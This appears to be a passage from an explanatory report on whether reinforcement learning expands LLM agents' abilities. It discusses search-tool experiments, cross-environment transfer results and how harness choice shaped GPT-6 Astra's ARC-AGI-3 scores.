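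The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Training makes the model more consistent on tasks it already handles and may bring out new behaviour on tasks just beyond its ability. This fits the ten-step example, where training helps only if the model can earn some reward on the shorter problems.

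### Questions that need two searches

Yue and colleagues studied problems that a model solves in a single response, and suggested that new abilities might need repeated interaction with an environment to develop. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, a model must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. The paper's measure, pass@(k, T), limits each of the k attempts to T rounds of interaction.

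One copy of a model received 200 demonstrations, and another underwent reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems. The table shows how many of 100 new problems each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where the search tool was available, each attempt could include up to five searches.

| Kind of problem | Original model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without the search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
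| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

In the last row, the advantage of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities.

The numbers are small, however. The trained model gained five problems of the last kind and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The trained model's lead over the SFT model is stronger evidence, since it solved nine problems that the SFT model didn't and missed only one that the SFT model solved.

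Zhai and colleagues attribute that lead to the learning signal because both models trained on the same problems. But the reinforcement learning model made eight attempts at each problem in each of ten passes through the set, for a total of 16,000 attempts, compared with 200 demonstrations for the SFT model. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that this difference could explain much of the lead.

### Training with some tools and testing with others

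New questions for the same search tool give a model new contexts, but ones similar to those in training. Xi and colleagues ran a harder test by training a model in one environment and testing it in others with different commands and observations. Besides WebShop, TextCraft and BabyAI, they used SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine, and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks described in text. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, of their 7-billion-weight model.

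| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score by about 41 points on average in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. Transfer within an environment was much better. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

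Training in SearchQA may have helped the model in WebShop by teaching it to write better queries and pick out the relevant parts of the results. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list. That would explain why its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. The WebShop score of the model trained first in TextCraft also fell, from 38.3 to 23.0, after further training in BabyAI.

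Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different model of about the same size and got worse results. The table gives success rates for the version that first learned from demonstrations.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
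| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environments fell, by 4.4 points on average. Part of this drop is forgetting, because the starting model had already been trained on demonstrations from every environment except Sokoban. But its Sokoban scores fell too. In a version without the demonstrations, Sokoban scores stayed about the same or rose slightly after training in other environments, so the demonstrations may have made the model's other skills easier to lose.

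Liu and colleagues found that models transferred better after training in environments with long descriptions and long tasks, but four environments are too few to establish this. They also tried adding irrelevant text during training, such as a remark in a household task that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Adding this text resembles the random variation in friction and gravity that helped the robot hand. With it, the model trained in WebShop scored 25.8 in ALFWorld instead of 17.0. The method improved the average result in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, though some individual scores fell.

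One response to weak transfer is to train in more environments. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained in all five at once did well in each, and that training in them one after another worked about as well. But once a model has trained in all five, none of them can be used to test how it does in an unfamiliar environment. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) proposes training on many kinds of task inside a single computer environment, where the model has to find the relevant material itself. The model could then attempt new tasks without having to learn new commands.

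These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion weights and mostly trained them in one environment at a time. They show that rewards from a single environment can produce narrow improvements even in a model with broad abilities. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which start with more abilities.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, tests commercial models in environments designed to be unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The XLand policies, by contrast, received their goals as an input. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed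 each level.

Scores rose quickly. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels results by the harness used, either Standard or Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, the adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to rely on its notes. The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much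 it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, more than it ever scored with the Standard harness. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

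News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI had measured the effect of the harness on Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest parts of the history once it grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%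 to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The company has an interest in making its model and software look good, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

### The model or the model with its harness

The same weights produced both of Astra's headline scores, but whether one agent or two took the test depends on whether the harness counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the harness is part of its environment, and one agent received different observations in the two runs. If the agent includes the harness, two different agents played the same games. A similar choice arises with Atari programs, where the step that shrinks the image can be counted as part of the player or part of its environment.

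The second description suits a test of a product, because people use a model and its harness together. The harness also updates an internal state after each action and observation, which Abel and colleagues describe as a bounded agent's job. Astra's weights stay fixed during a game, so it can improve only through in-context adaptation, and the harness determines how much of its earlier work it can use. But the harness doesn't discover the rules of a game. Astra wrote the notes itself, in a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves, and produced the reasoning that the adapter preserved.

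The boundary is even less clear in a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. These programs were not part of the model when the game began, but they helped choose its later moves. ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

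OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before acting, with their earlier reasoning still available. A harness that removes the earlier reasoning puts the model in conditions unlike its training. Part of the difference between the two scores may therefore be a generalisation gap caused by the harness, even though the games are the same.

These scores don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. ARC Prize tested Astra only after its reinforcement learning. Astra and Sol may also differ in their pretraining, size and demonstrations as well as their rewards, so the improvement from one to the other can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI trained its models on games that resemble the public ones. If it did, the test would be closer to XLand's new tasks from a familiar generator than to a wholly unfamiliar environment.

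ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which many real tasks lack.

A developer could measure what reinforcement learning contributes by saving a copy of the model just before that stage and training a second copy by SFT on the same number of generated attempts. The saved copy, the SFT copy and the model trained with reinforcement learning would then play the same unseen games, with the same harness and limits on reasoning. Repeating each game many times would also show whether reinforcement learning had made new solutions possible or only made existing ones more reliable. The developer would need to run the comparison with more than one harness, because a harness that suits the model trained with reinforcement learning may put the saved copy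 at a disadvantage.
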